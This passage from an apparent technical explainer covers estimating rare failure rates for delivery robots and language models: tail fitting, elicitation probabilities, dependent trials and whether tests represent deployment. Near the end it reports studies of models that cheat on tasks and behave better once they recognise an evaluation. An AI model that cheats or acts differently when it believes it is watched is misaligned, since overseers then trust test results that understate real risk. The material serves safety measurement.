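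The team simulated one hour of traffic at each intersection five times, using a model that had learned to drive from more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. They scored each encounter by its minimum time to collision and fitted a generalized Pareto tail. When they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% intervals for the recorded crash rates, and the average error was 0.61 crashes per year. When they combined the five hours before fitting, only three predictions fell within the intervals, though the average error was slightly lower, at 0.56 crashes per year.

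This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were so few crashes that the intervals are wide. At an intersection with three crashes in three years, any prediction from 0.21 to 2.92 per year counted as correct. A guess of one crash per year at every intersection would have fallen within four of the five intervals, with an average error of 0.53. That guess benefits from hindsight, whereas Liu and colleagues predicted without crash records. Still, the test can show only that the method gives roughly the right order of magnitude.

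The calculation also scaled results from simulated morning rush hours up to all 8,760 hours of the year, which assumes that traffic is always as heavy as in the morning rush.

The fitted shape can also be unstable. At one intersection, ξ ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across five simulated hours of the same traffic. Combining those hours produced a fitted tail that ended about 0.2 seconds short of a crash, so the model gave crashes zero probability, even though two had occurred there in three years.

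Yue and colleagues used real near misses, taken from 11 hours of video, and compared their predictions with insurance records of rear-end crashes from 2013 to 2015. They report that their way of choosing the threshold predicted crashes more accurately than the plots did. But the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The text gives 3,310 near misses and 43 crashes, while the counts for the individual sites add up to 1,920 and 25. For one intersection, the paper lists 327 near misses in total and 407 extreme ones. Until someone resolves these inconsistencies, the paper's accuracy figures deserve little weight.

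### Whether near misses and crashes have the same causes

Extrapolating from near misses assumes that crashes are more severe versions of the same events. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes near misses as precursors of crashes and estimates crash risk from encounters that Waymo's sensors recorded in three American cities. But near misses and crashes may have different causes. A delivery robot's near misses might mostly involve pedestrians who step in front of it and are detected late, while its first collision might involve someone lying on the sidewalk whom it never detects. The near misses with pedestrians who step in front of the robot would contain no information about collisions with people it never detects, however many the company recorded.

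The Leeds study provides some indirect evidence for this objection. The driving model produced realistic near misses but very unrealistic crashes. Its simulations implied 47,304 crashes per year at one intersection, where police records showed 2.67, and none at others. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of near misses but hardly any crashes. The model evidently could not learn how drivers crash just from examples of how they get into and out of near misses.

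Supporters of extreme value theory can reply that the method uses only the most severe near misses. A high threshold excludes the rest, so ordinary near misses don't have to resemble crashes. An analyst can also model each type of crash separately, with a suitable measure for each. In *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, a review of such measures, Salah, Li and Wang (2026) conclude that none works for every situation. The simplest form of time to collision, for example, suits a car following another in a straight line but not one turning across traffic.

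The reply is convincing for failures that develop gradually. A robot that brakes a little too late will usually have many close calls before it hits someone, and we can learn a good deal from their frequency about how often it will hit someone. The reply doesn't hold for failures that arrive without warning. These may matter more for software than for human drivers, because an object detector may miss one kind of object every time, whereas a driver's reaction time varies continuously. If that object never appeared during the supervised trips, no method based on scores from those trips can account for it.

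The company therefore needs other evidence about sudden failures. For the brakes, it could run a million stops on a test bench. If none failed, the 95% bound would be 3 failures per million stops. For a robot that brakes 20 times per trip, that is 0.6 failures per 10,000 trips, provided that the bench wears the brakes as the sidewalk does. No equally simple test exists for an object that the robot has never encountered.

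## Forecasting a language model's worst responses

A language model can answer the same prompt thousands of times, and it chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that drew a harmless answer once may draw a harmful one on another try. The chance of a harmful answer can therefore serve as the prompt's severity score, even if the prompt has never drawn one. Jones and colleagues use this score to forecast a model's worst responses to many more prompts than its developers have tested. A delivery robot can't repeat a trip under identical conditions, so its severity score has to come from a measurement such as the gap to the nearest person.

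### The chance that a prompt goes wrong

It is hard to estimate this chance from a single answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the shares were 1.6% and 64%, so the two models would have seemed equally safe in a test with one answer per request.

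Jones and colleagues use the term elicitation probability for the chance that a random answer to a given prompt shows the behavior in question. An analyst can measure it directly by drawing many answers and counting those that show the behavior, but rare behavior requires far more answers. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the analyst needs tens of thousands of answers to a single prompt to measure it well.

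Token probabilities can be used to estimate the chance of a harmful answer with less computation than repeated sampling. A model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An analyst can write down a harmful sentence in advance and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. This takes one pass through the model, even if the probability is 1 in a billion. But the model could give the same information in many other sentences, so the probability of this one understates the chance of a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues used token probabilities for most of their tests and repeated sampling for a smaller test.

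### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Most elicitation probabilities lie close to zero, and none can exceed 1, so a straight line through the raw values would soon give impossible forecasts. Jones and colleagues instead convert each probability p into the score

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. Probabilities of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5 become −1.93, −0.83 and 0.37. The new score has no upper limit, and every value converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

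Let S(ψ) be the share of all possible prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that, for high scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

This is the exponential tail from the previous section, with the shape ξ fixed at zero, applied to the converted score. Extreme value theory also allows other shapes. Jones and colleagues defend this one partly by arguing that searching more prompts for the worst one resembles training a model for longer, which improves results along a similar curve. The analogy is loose, so the case for the line depends mainly on how accurate its predictions are.

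To make a forecast, the analyst ranks the m evaluation prompts by score and gives the i-th highest an estimated share of i/(m + 1). The analyst then fits a line to the ten highest scores by least squares. The worst of n deployment prompts should score close to the level that 1 prompt in n exceeds, which the line puts at

ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

(The paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed.)

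Suppose a company tests a customer-service assistant with 100 prompts that try to extract another customer's home address, and the assistant refuses every time. The table shows the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.

| Rank | Elicitation probability | ψ | Log of rank/101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | −1.53 | −4.62 |
| 2 | 0.0040 | −1.71 | −3.92 |
| 3 | 0.0020 | −1.83 | −3.52 |
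| 4 | 0.0015 | −1.87 | −3.23 |
| 5 | 0.0010 | −1.93 | −3.01 |
| 6 | 0.0007 | −1.98 | −2.82 |
| 7 | 0.0005 | −2.03 | −2.67 |
| 8 | 0.0004 | −2.06 | −2.54 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | −2.09 | −2.42 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | −2.14 | −2.31 |

The fitted line is log S = −3.86ψ − 10.50. For 10,000 prompts, log n is 9.21, so ψ is −0.33, which converts back to a probability of 0.25. No prompt in the test works more than 1% of the time, but the line predicts that the most effective of 10,000 prompts would work about a quarter of the time.

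With only ten points, a single prompt can change the forecast substantially. The forecast would be 0.49 if the top prompt had an elicitation probability of 0.03 instead of 0.01, and 0.17 if it had a probability of 0.005.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another language model wrote 100,000 prompts, which they divided into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For two Claude models and their base models, they forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment set and compared the forecast with the actual value. They also compared the method, which fits a line to the top ten evaluation scores, with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all of them.

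The average error was 1.7 powers of ten for the line and 2.4 for the baseline, or factors of about 50 and 250. The line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures for the line cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Because many of the probabilities were tiny, the average error in the probabilities themselves was still below 0.02. The average error fell from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 evaluation prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

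The line's forecast was too low 34% of the time, which is much better than the baseline's 72% but still far above the 5% allowed for a 95% upper bound.

Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000. The 72% figure covers the whole range of sizes, including evaluation sets of only 100 prompts.

In the smaller test with repeated sampling, the team drew 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and forecast the worst of up to 10,000 prompts. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of about 3. This test was easier in some ways, because the deployment sets were smaller and the probabilities were large enough to measure by sampling.

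A company may care less about the worst prompt than about whether any prompt gets a harmful answer. If 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too, by sampling elicitation probabilities from the evaluation set and the fitted line. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

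### What the same prompts can guarantee

None of these forecasts has a guaranteed confidence level, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. The distribution-free methods from the earlier sections do guarantee one, but their bounds are much higher than the forecasts. From the 100 prompts in the example, the company can say with 95% confidence that at most 2.95% of all possible prompts have an elicitation probability above 0.01, the highest value in the test. In a deployment of 10,000 prompts, that allows an average of up to 295 such prompts, whereas the fitted line predicts about 100.

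Each of those 295 prompts might elicit the response every time, so the distribution-free upper bound on the worst prompt's elicitation probability is 1, compared with the forecast of 0.25.

Adding evaluation prompts would help only slowly. If the 100 evaluation prompts and 10,000 deployment prompts come from the same distribution, each of the 10,100 is equally likely to be the worst, so there is about a 1% chance that the company has already tested the worst one. To raise that chance to 95%, the company would need 19 evaluation prompts for every deployment prompt, or 190,000 in all. The forecast needs only 100 because it assumes that the line stays straight.

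### Why the line can miss

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast's error into three parts. The first is noise in the ranks. The method treats the highest of 100 scores as one that 1 prompt in 101 exceeds, but by luck it may be one that only 1 in 500 exceeds. In that case, scores appear to rise faster with rarity than they do. On average, this noise makes forecasts from the top ten scores too high. For 44 evaluation prompts and 891 deployment prompts, with a perfectly straight tail, the average forecast matches the worst of about 2,400 prompts instead of 891. The paper derives corrections that remove this bias but not the scatter around the average.

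The second part comes from curvature. If high scores become rare faster than the line implies, the forecast is too high, and if they become rare more slowly, it is too low. The third part arises when the evaluation set, by chance, lacks a rare kind of prompt that the deployment set contains. All ten points then describe ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. In the example, one unusual phrasing of the request for an address might work almost every time, and a line through ordinary prompts could not predict that.

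Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times with fresh samples. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. With 44 evaluation prompts, at the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the actual highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were neither consistently better nor consistently worse for larger models.

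These figures cover one kind of behavior and 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used. The forecast also doesn't always err in the same direction. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to other scores on WildChat, such as reply length, it was often too high, apparently because those scores approach a ceiling. A company therefore can't make the forecast safe by multiplying it by a standard correction factor.

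Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the line may reflect the mix of prompts in a dataset more than the model's behavior. If so, a line fitted to one set of prompts would predict failures poorly on another, even for the same model.

### Training a model to fail predictably

If ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, use the model's behavior on the evaluation set to forecast its behavior on the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

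A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so the researchers block adjustments that would directly raise a prompt's risk score. In a run without this rule, which also kept the same split throughout, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

Tests of the full method used two settings. In the first, a language model is given a password and told never to reveal it, and the prompts are attempts to extract it. In the second, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps. Both settings include a rare, dangerous kind of task that a small evaluation set usually misses, so the original forecasts were bound to be poor.

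Training reduced the squared error on new tasks by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in the grid, so the error itself fell by factors of about 8 and 4. The password model's highest chance of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

The natural comparison for the new method is ordinary safety training, which simply lowers the risk scores. In the password game, this training reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In the grid, directly training the agent to perform better reduced the error by a factor of 15, the same as the new method. The new method did better there only after a further correction to both sets of forecasts, with a factor of 52 compared with 26 for direct training.

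In the first attempts on real toxic prompts, training improved the forecasts but ruined the models, and most of the replies the team checked consisted of asterisks. A version that limits how far each score can move reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. Models trained this way answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The password score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could get a low score and still leak the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where the leak came after the first token, and the trained version leaked it in none. A company that trains on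 a severity score would need a similar check with a measure it did not train on.

### Measuring small probabilities with fewer answers

The forecast also depends on accurate elicitation probabilities for the top ten prompts. Angell and colleagues estimate these from real answers, using far fewer samples than plain sampling would need. They first make an unsafe version of the model by partly removing the pattern of internal activity that leads it to refuse requests. This version often gives harmful answers, so a modest sample contains many.

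The team then uses importance sampling to correct for having drawn the answers from the unsafe version instead of the original model. If the original model would write a particular answer with probability P and the unsafe version would write it with probability Q, the answer counts as P/Q if it is harmful and zero if it is harmless. For instance, a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in a million under the original and 1 in 1,000 under the unsafe version counts as 0.001. The average over all sampled answers estimates the original model's elicitation probability.

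The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals. It also relies on a second model to judge which answers are harmful, and that second model's mistakes carry over into the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering.

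A prompt's exact wording can greatly change their estimates. The team had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the most harmful rewording raised the estimate for the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Sampling 10,000 ordinary answers could check the second estimate but not the first. When the team drew 100 answers per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B, at least one was harmful for 11% of a sample of original requests, and for 61% when the team used each request's worst rewording. So a low elicitation probability for one wording is poor evidence that the request itself is safe.

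Angell and colleagues also predict the highest elicitation probability among n new prompts, but without fitting a line. If a share F of evaluation prompts have an elicitation probability at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds that level is about 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 1% of evaluation prompts exceed the level, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is about 63%.

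The predictions agreed well with the results on held-out prompts, but the team had split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so the evaluation and held-out sets must have contained many versions of the same requests. The formula gives a chance of zero for any level that no evaluation prompt exceeded, however large n is. Forecasting higher levels still requires the straight line or a similar assumption. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates as inputs to that forecast. This would reduce the measurement error in each score but leave the three errors that Schwarzer and Niekum describe.

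Pernice and Aranguri report a larger saving with a different method. They blend a model with an unsafe version in varying proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extrapolate the trend back to the original model. They could distinguish requests the model would occasionally fulfill from those it would not fulfill in 100,000 tries as well as plain sampling could, using up to 30 times fewer answers. Their method also beat importance sampling in this test of one small model. But it adds a second extrapolation, and the trend across blends is an observed pattern that may not hold for other models.

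For models whose internals are private, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split a rare event into a chain of more common ones. They find a severity level that, say, 10% of prompts exceed, generate new prompts above that level, find the level that 10% of those exceed, and repeat. Three steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often prompts make models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The prompts come from an artificial distribution that makes the calculation possible, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

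## Checking whether the trials are independent

The zero-failure bound of 3 in 10,000 assumes that the delivery robot's 10,000 trips are independent. If trips on the same site-day tend to succeed or fail together, they amount to fewer than 10,000 independent trials, and the bound is too low.

### A thousand clean trips that count as one

Suppose the robot downloads a map every morning, and it collides on every trip that day if the map is corrupted but never otherwise. If the map is corrupted with probability r, the robot gets through the day without a collision with probability 1 − r, whether it makes one trip or a thousand.

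If trips on the same day either all fail or all succeed, a thousand clean trips from one day contain no more information about the failure rate r than a single clean trip. The 95% upper bound on r is then 95%, the value at which a clean day has a 5% chance. An analyst who treated the thousand trips as independent would report an upper bound of 0.3%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe the same effect in tests of safety software for a nuclear power plant. If the software has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each test but the outcomes are perfectly correlated, the probability of seeing no failures is 0.9999, however many tests are run.

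Conditions that change between batches of trips but stay the same within a batch, such as the map, break independence. Trips can share a flaw and still be independent. If the robot's software always misjudges black dogs, and black dogs turn up at random, every trip has the same chance of meeting one, and that chance is part of p.

### Sources of dependence

Vehicles that rely on the same software or servers can fail together. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on the Chinese company Baidu reports that at least 100 of its robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, during a system failure. Counting this as 100 independent failures would exaggerate how often the system fails, and counting each vehicle's earlier trips as independent evidence that the system would keep working would be just as wrong.

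Weather has a similar effect within a city. In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service after a storm left several cars unable to get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

One vehicle's trouble can also cause another's. During a power outage in the same city in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day, and sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says so many requests arrived at once that they formed a backlog, and some of the delays added to the congestion. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, notes some robotaxis blocked others.

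An AI agent's memory can make its trials dependent. If the agent saves a wrong note about where a customer's files are, it may fail every later task that uses the note. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for simulated factory robots, has the same problem because each job starts in the state the last one left. It therefore recommends treating a whole run of jobs as the statistical unit, or accounting for the dependence within each run.

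Copies of one model don't provide independent trials. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had one AI agent hand its work to a second on simulated retail and financial tasks. When the agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Some of this overlap may have occurred because the second agent was working from the first one's faulty output. But the agents' failures were less closely linked when the second agent used a different model, so sharing a model probably explains some of the overlap.

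Each source of dependence leaves a different pattern of events in the record.

| Source | Example | Pattern in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Software or servers | A bad update reaches every robot | The same failure at many sites at once |
| Weather | An icy morning | Events at neighboring sites on the same date |
| Site | A blind corner | Events at one site on many dates |
| Supervisor | Someone who intervenes early | More interventions on one person's shifts |
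| Repeated prompts | Rewordings of one request | The same outcome for similar prompts |
| Agent's memory | A wrong note | A run of failures that ends when the memory is cleared |

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues mention robot tests that continue past sunset, so the light changes between trials. If the same person also supervises every evening shift, an analyst can't separate the effect of the light from that of the supervisor.

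### Making the batch the trial

The safest fix is to count batches instead of trips, for example by treating each site-day as one trial, as described earlier. The Clopper–Pearson bound then keeps its guarantee however strongly trips within a site-day depend on each other, as long as the site-days are independent.

The example record has 100 site-days and 3 prevented collisions. If all 3 fell on one day, 1 trial in 100 contained an event, and the 95% upper bound is 4.7% of site-days. If they fell on three different days, the bound is 7.6%.

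The bound applies only to how often a site-day contains at least one prevented collision. It is therefore lower when the collisions fall on the same day, even though the robot would have hit the same number of people.

For the same reason, the company can't divide 4.7% by the 100 trips in a day and report 4.7 collisions in 10,000 trips. That would assume that a bad day has only one collision, but the only bad day on record had three. If every bad day had three, the rate would be 14 in 10,000. The batch bound alone doesn't rule out a collision on every trip of a bad day, as with the corrupted map, which would make the rate 4.7% of all trips.

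The company can make the division valid by stopping all the robots at a site for the rest of the day after the first collision, quickly enough to prevent a second. No site-day can then have more than one collision, so a bound of 4.7% of site-days implies at most 4.7 collisions per 10,000 scheduled trips, even if trips on the same day are dependent.

A batch also has to be large enough to keep dependent trials together. An icy spell can affect a site for a week, and a blind corner affects it every day. Suppose the 100 site-days came from 10 sites with 10 days each, and the company wants to expand to similar sites. Each site is then one trial. The bound on the share of sites where supervisors would have to prevent a collision within 10 days is 39% if all 3 prevented collisions happened at one site, and 61% if they happened at three different sites.

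If the company suspects that trips on the same day are dependent, it should plan for more days and fewer trips per day. If it had spread the same 10,000 trips over 1,000 site-days, with 10 trips on each, and seen no collisions, the upper bound on the share of site-days with a collision would be 0.3% instead of 3%.

### Effective sample size

Counting batches treats the trips within each batch as if they might all stand or fall together, which is often too pessimistic. A common compromise estimates how many independent trips would contain as much information as the actual ones. For n trips in batches of m, this effective sample size is

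n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two trips in the same batch. It is zero for independent trips and 1 if they always have the same outcome. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the extra chance that a second trip fails, given that another trip in the same batch failed.

The formula comes from the variance of the number of failures. If a batch has m independent trips, each with failure probability p, that variance is m × p(1 − p). A correlation of ρ between trips adds a covariance term for every pair, which multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The observed failure rate then varies as much as it would in an independent sample smaller by that factor.

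With batches of 100, a small correlation has a large effect. The table shows the result for 10,000 trips without a collision.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Zero-failure bound per 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 917 | 33 |
| 1 | 100 | 295 |

The formula works well when failures are common. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, it takes about 356 independent trials of each of two control programs to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. If a team runs its trials in batches of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the team needs about 680 trials of each program. With hundreds of failures, the team can also measure the correlation well.

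For rare failures, the formula is only an approximation, because the zero-failure bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures, not on the variance. This difference alone may be harmless. Suppose collisions happen only on certain bad days, when each trip has a 1% chance of a collision. The correlation is then about 0.01. If no collisions are observed, the exact bound is 4.7 in 10,000, so the formula's bound of 6.0 in 10,000 is conservative.

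ρ can't be estimated reliably from a record with few failures, or at all from a record with none. If the 3 prevented collisions happened on the same day, the usual estimate is about 0.02, and the effective sample size is about 3,400. If they happened on three different days, the estimate is about zero, and the effective sample size is 10,000.

A company might then use the correlation among its near misses instead. Suppose that correlation is 0.01, and the company reports a bound of 6 collisions in 10,000 trips after 100 site-days without a collision. Suppose also that the map is corrupted on 1% of site-days, and that every trip on those days ends in a collision. The true collision rate is then 100 in 10,000, but there is a 37% chance that the map was never corrupted during the 100 site-days. The reported bound would therefore be too low in at least 37% of such programs, rather than the intended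 5%.

### Looking for clusters

One way to check for dependence is to compare the gaps between events with those that independent trips would produce. With 20 near misses in 10,000 trips, the average gap is about 500 trips. If the trips are independent, about 2 of the 19 gaps (10%) should be shorter than 50 trips. The chance of 8 or more gaps that short would be only about 1 in 5,000, so finding 8 would be strong evidence that near misses cluster.

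Another check is to count the events in each batch. If the trials are independent, the same 20 near misses should leave about 82 site-days with none, 16 with one and 2 with more than one. The chance of all 3 prevented collisions falling on the same site-day would be about 1 in 10,000, so if they did, the company should look for a shared cause.

Three collisions on three different days would be weak evidence that the trials are independent. Suppose 3% of site-days are dangerous, and each trip on those days has a 1% chance of a collision. This dependence is enough to halve the effective sample size, yet about a fifth of records with exactly three collisions would still have them on three different days.

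Comparing sites has the same weakness. If the company worked at 10 equally safe sites, each would average 2 of the 20 near misses. But in about 11% of such records, at least one site would have 6 or more by chance. So an analyst who sees 6 near misses at one site can't be sure that the site is more dangerous.

If the robot will keep working at the same 10 sites in the same proportions, and the trips at each site are independent, the zero-failure bound on its average collision rate remains valid even if the sites really differ. The difference becomes a problem when the company uses those sites as a sample of others.

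These checks are more informative when failures are common. Bhardwaj and colleagues used one such check on 19 sets of agent runs, measuring whether a failure made another more likely within the next 10 runs. The largest design effect was 1.15, which would widen their confidence intervals by about 7%. To be cautious, they repeated their main calculations with a design effect of 1.5, and the guaranteed success rates fell by at most 2.7 percentage points.

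The lack of clusters is some evidence against dependence between neighboring runs. But the whole experiment took about four hours on a single day. Any condition that lasted throughout, such as a server setting, would have affected every run equally without producing clusters.

### When dependence changes the conclusion

Published work on dependent tests shows that moderate dependence often does little harm, but even a small chance of extreme dependence can do a lot. Salako and Zhao use a model published by the statistician J. Klotz in 1973, whose two parameters are the overall failure probability p and the probability λ that one failure is immediately followed by another. The tests are independent if λ equals p, while failures and successes both cluster if λ is larger.

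For small p, the chance of n clean tests in this model is about e^(−n(1 − λ)p). Setting it equal to 5% gives a bound of

3 / (n(1 − λ)).

If half of all failures are followed by another (λ = 0.5), the bound for 10,000 clean trips doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000. At λ = 0.9, it is 30 in 10,000. The formula no longer holds near λ = 1, where adding more trips does not lower the bound, as with the corrupted map.

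A clean record doesn't reveal λ, so Salako and Zhao ask what an assessor who is unsure of it should conclude. The assessor states a few beliefs, such as a 5% probability that the tests are positively correlated. Salako and Zhao then find the least favorable prior distribution that fits those beliefs. In their examples, the required failure probability was at most 1 in 10,000. As clean tests accumulated, the assessor's confidence at first rose almost as fast as with independent tests, but then peaked and fell toward zero.

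Confidence can fall because any system with independent failures, even a very good one, will eventually fail a test. After enough clean tests, the best remaining explanation is a system with perfectly correlated tests and a failure probability just above the limit. Few engineers would put the whole 5% on this worst case, but it has practical counterparts, such as a test set in which every test is too easy or a broken failure detector. More clean tests from the same setup can't rule these out.

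Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate how possible correlation changes the bound after 100,000 clean tests. In one example, an assessor who assumes independence gets a 99% bound of 4.7 failures in 100,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35% probability of positive correlation, the bound rises to about 1 in 10, more than 2,000 times higher. A claim of 99% confidence allows only 1% doubt, and more clean tests do not reduce the probability of most of the rival explanations that fit a clean record perfectly.

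If a system is simple enough that it may have no faults, clean tests raise confidence towards a limit instead of making it collapse, because a faultless system would also pass any number of tests. For an assessor who is initially 70% confident that the system is faultless and assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation, the limit is about 93%, so no number of clean tests would bring confidence to 95%.

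Doubts about negative correlation, where one failure makes the next less likely, had no visible effect on confidence after tests with no failures. Deliberately mixing hard cases with easy ones would be a reason to suspect this kind of correlation.

A few isolated failures among successes can help by showing that the tests are not perfectly correlated, since perfectly correlated tests would all have the same outcome. In an example with self-driving cars, confidence could then approach 100%, but each extra failure greatly increased the required mileage, and consecutive failures increased it further.

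This last result depends heavily on the Klotz model, in which the strength of the dependence never changes. In the model, a single collision with a black dog would rule out perfect correlation, but it wouldn't rule out a corrupted map on another day. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the model can't represent software updates or seasonal weather. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) returns to independent tests for its main results but repeats the warning that small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

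Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the betting method from the section on counts and times doesn't need independence, because each bet only has to be fair given everything that happened before it. Without independence, though, a tester who reaches $20 can reject only the claim that every trip had at least a 1% chance of failing, given the trips before it. Suppose the map is corrupted on 5% of mornings and the tester makes 400 trips in one day. On the other 95% of mornings, the tester reaches $20 and correctly rejects the claim, since the first clean trip shows that the map is good. But the next morning's map still has a 5% chance of being corrupted.

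Preventing dependence is often easier than correcting for it. Salako and Zhao consider it reasonable to assume independence when a system and its surroundings effectively reset between tests. A developer can arrange this for an AI agent by clearing its memory and restoring its files after every task. However, if the agent will keep its memory in deployment, those tests measure a different system from the one customers will use.

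## Checking whether supervised trials represent deployment

The bound applies to deployment only if the supervised trials are representative of it as well as independent. If the delivery robot made 10,000 independent trips on wide, dry sidewalks, we would still learn almost nothing about how often it fails on narrow, icy ones.

### How supervised trips differ from deployment

Companies tend to start testing where they expect the least trouble. The robot's first sites might be office parks with broad paths, while the planned deployment includes old town centers with steps and café tables.

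Supervisors also affect the record by canceling trips. If a supervisor cancels a trip because of snow or a street festival, the log shows neither a trial nor an intervention. Suppose supervisors canceled 1 in 100 planned trips for such reasons. If the unsupervised robot makes those trips anyway, 1% of its trips will take place in conditions that the record excludes. Taking over early has a similar effect within a trip, because the robot never reaches the situation that worried the supervisor.

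The people who interact with the system also differ between trials and deployment. Employees who test a robot know to wait until it stops before opening the lid, but new customers don't. Early testers of an AI agent may write careful requests, while later users leave out details or try to make it misbehave. Deployment can also change people's habits. For example, teenagers may start jumping in front of the robot once they discover that it always stops.

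The company can look for some of these differences in advance by comparing the supervised trips with a random sample of the orders it expects. Addresses and delivery times are easy to compare, but the orders won't show how people will treat a robot with no supervisor behind it.

### Systems that behave differently when observed

An AI agent may behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

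That figure doesn't show whether the model behaved differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a closer measure. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect. An analyst needs both, because a bound from tests is too low if the model is more careful in tests than in use, and unnecessarily high if it is less careful.

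In a small test described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), models worked on a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a test whose prompt included this line would underestimate Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on the task by a factor of about five.

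*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct purpose or a wrong one shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions. So an agent that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave better, and a company has to measure the gap on real tasks.

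### Correcting the bound for a mismatch

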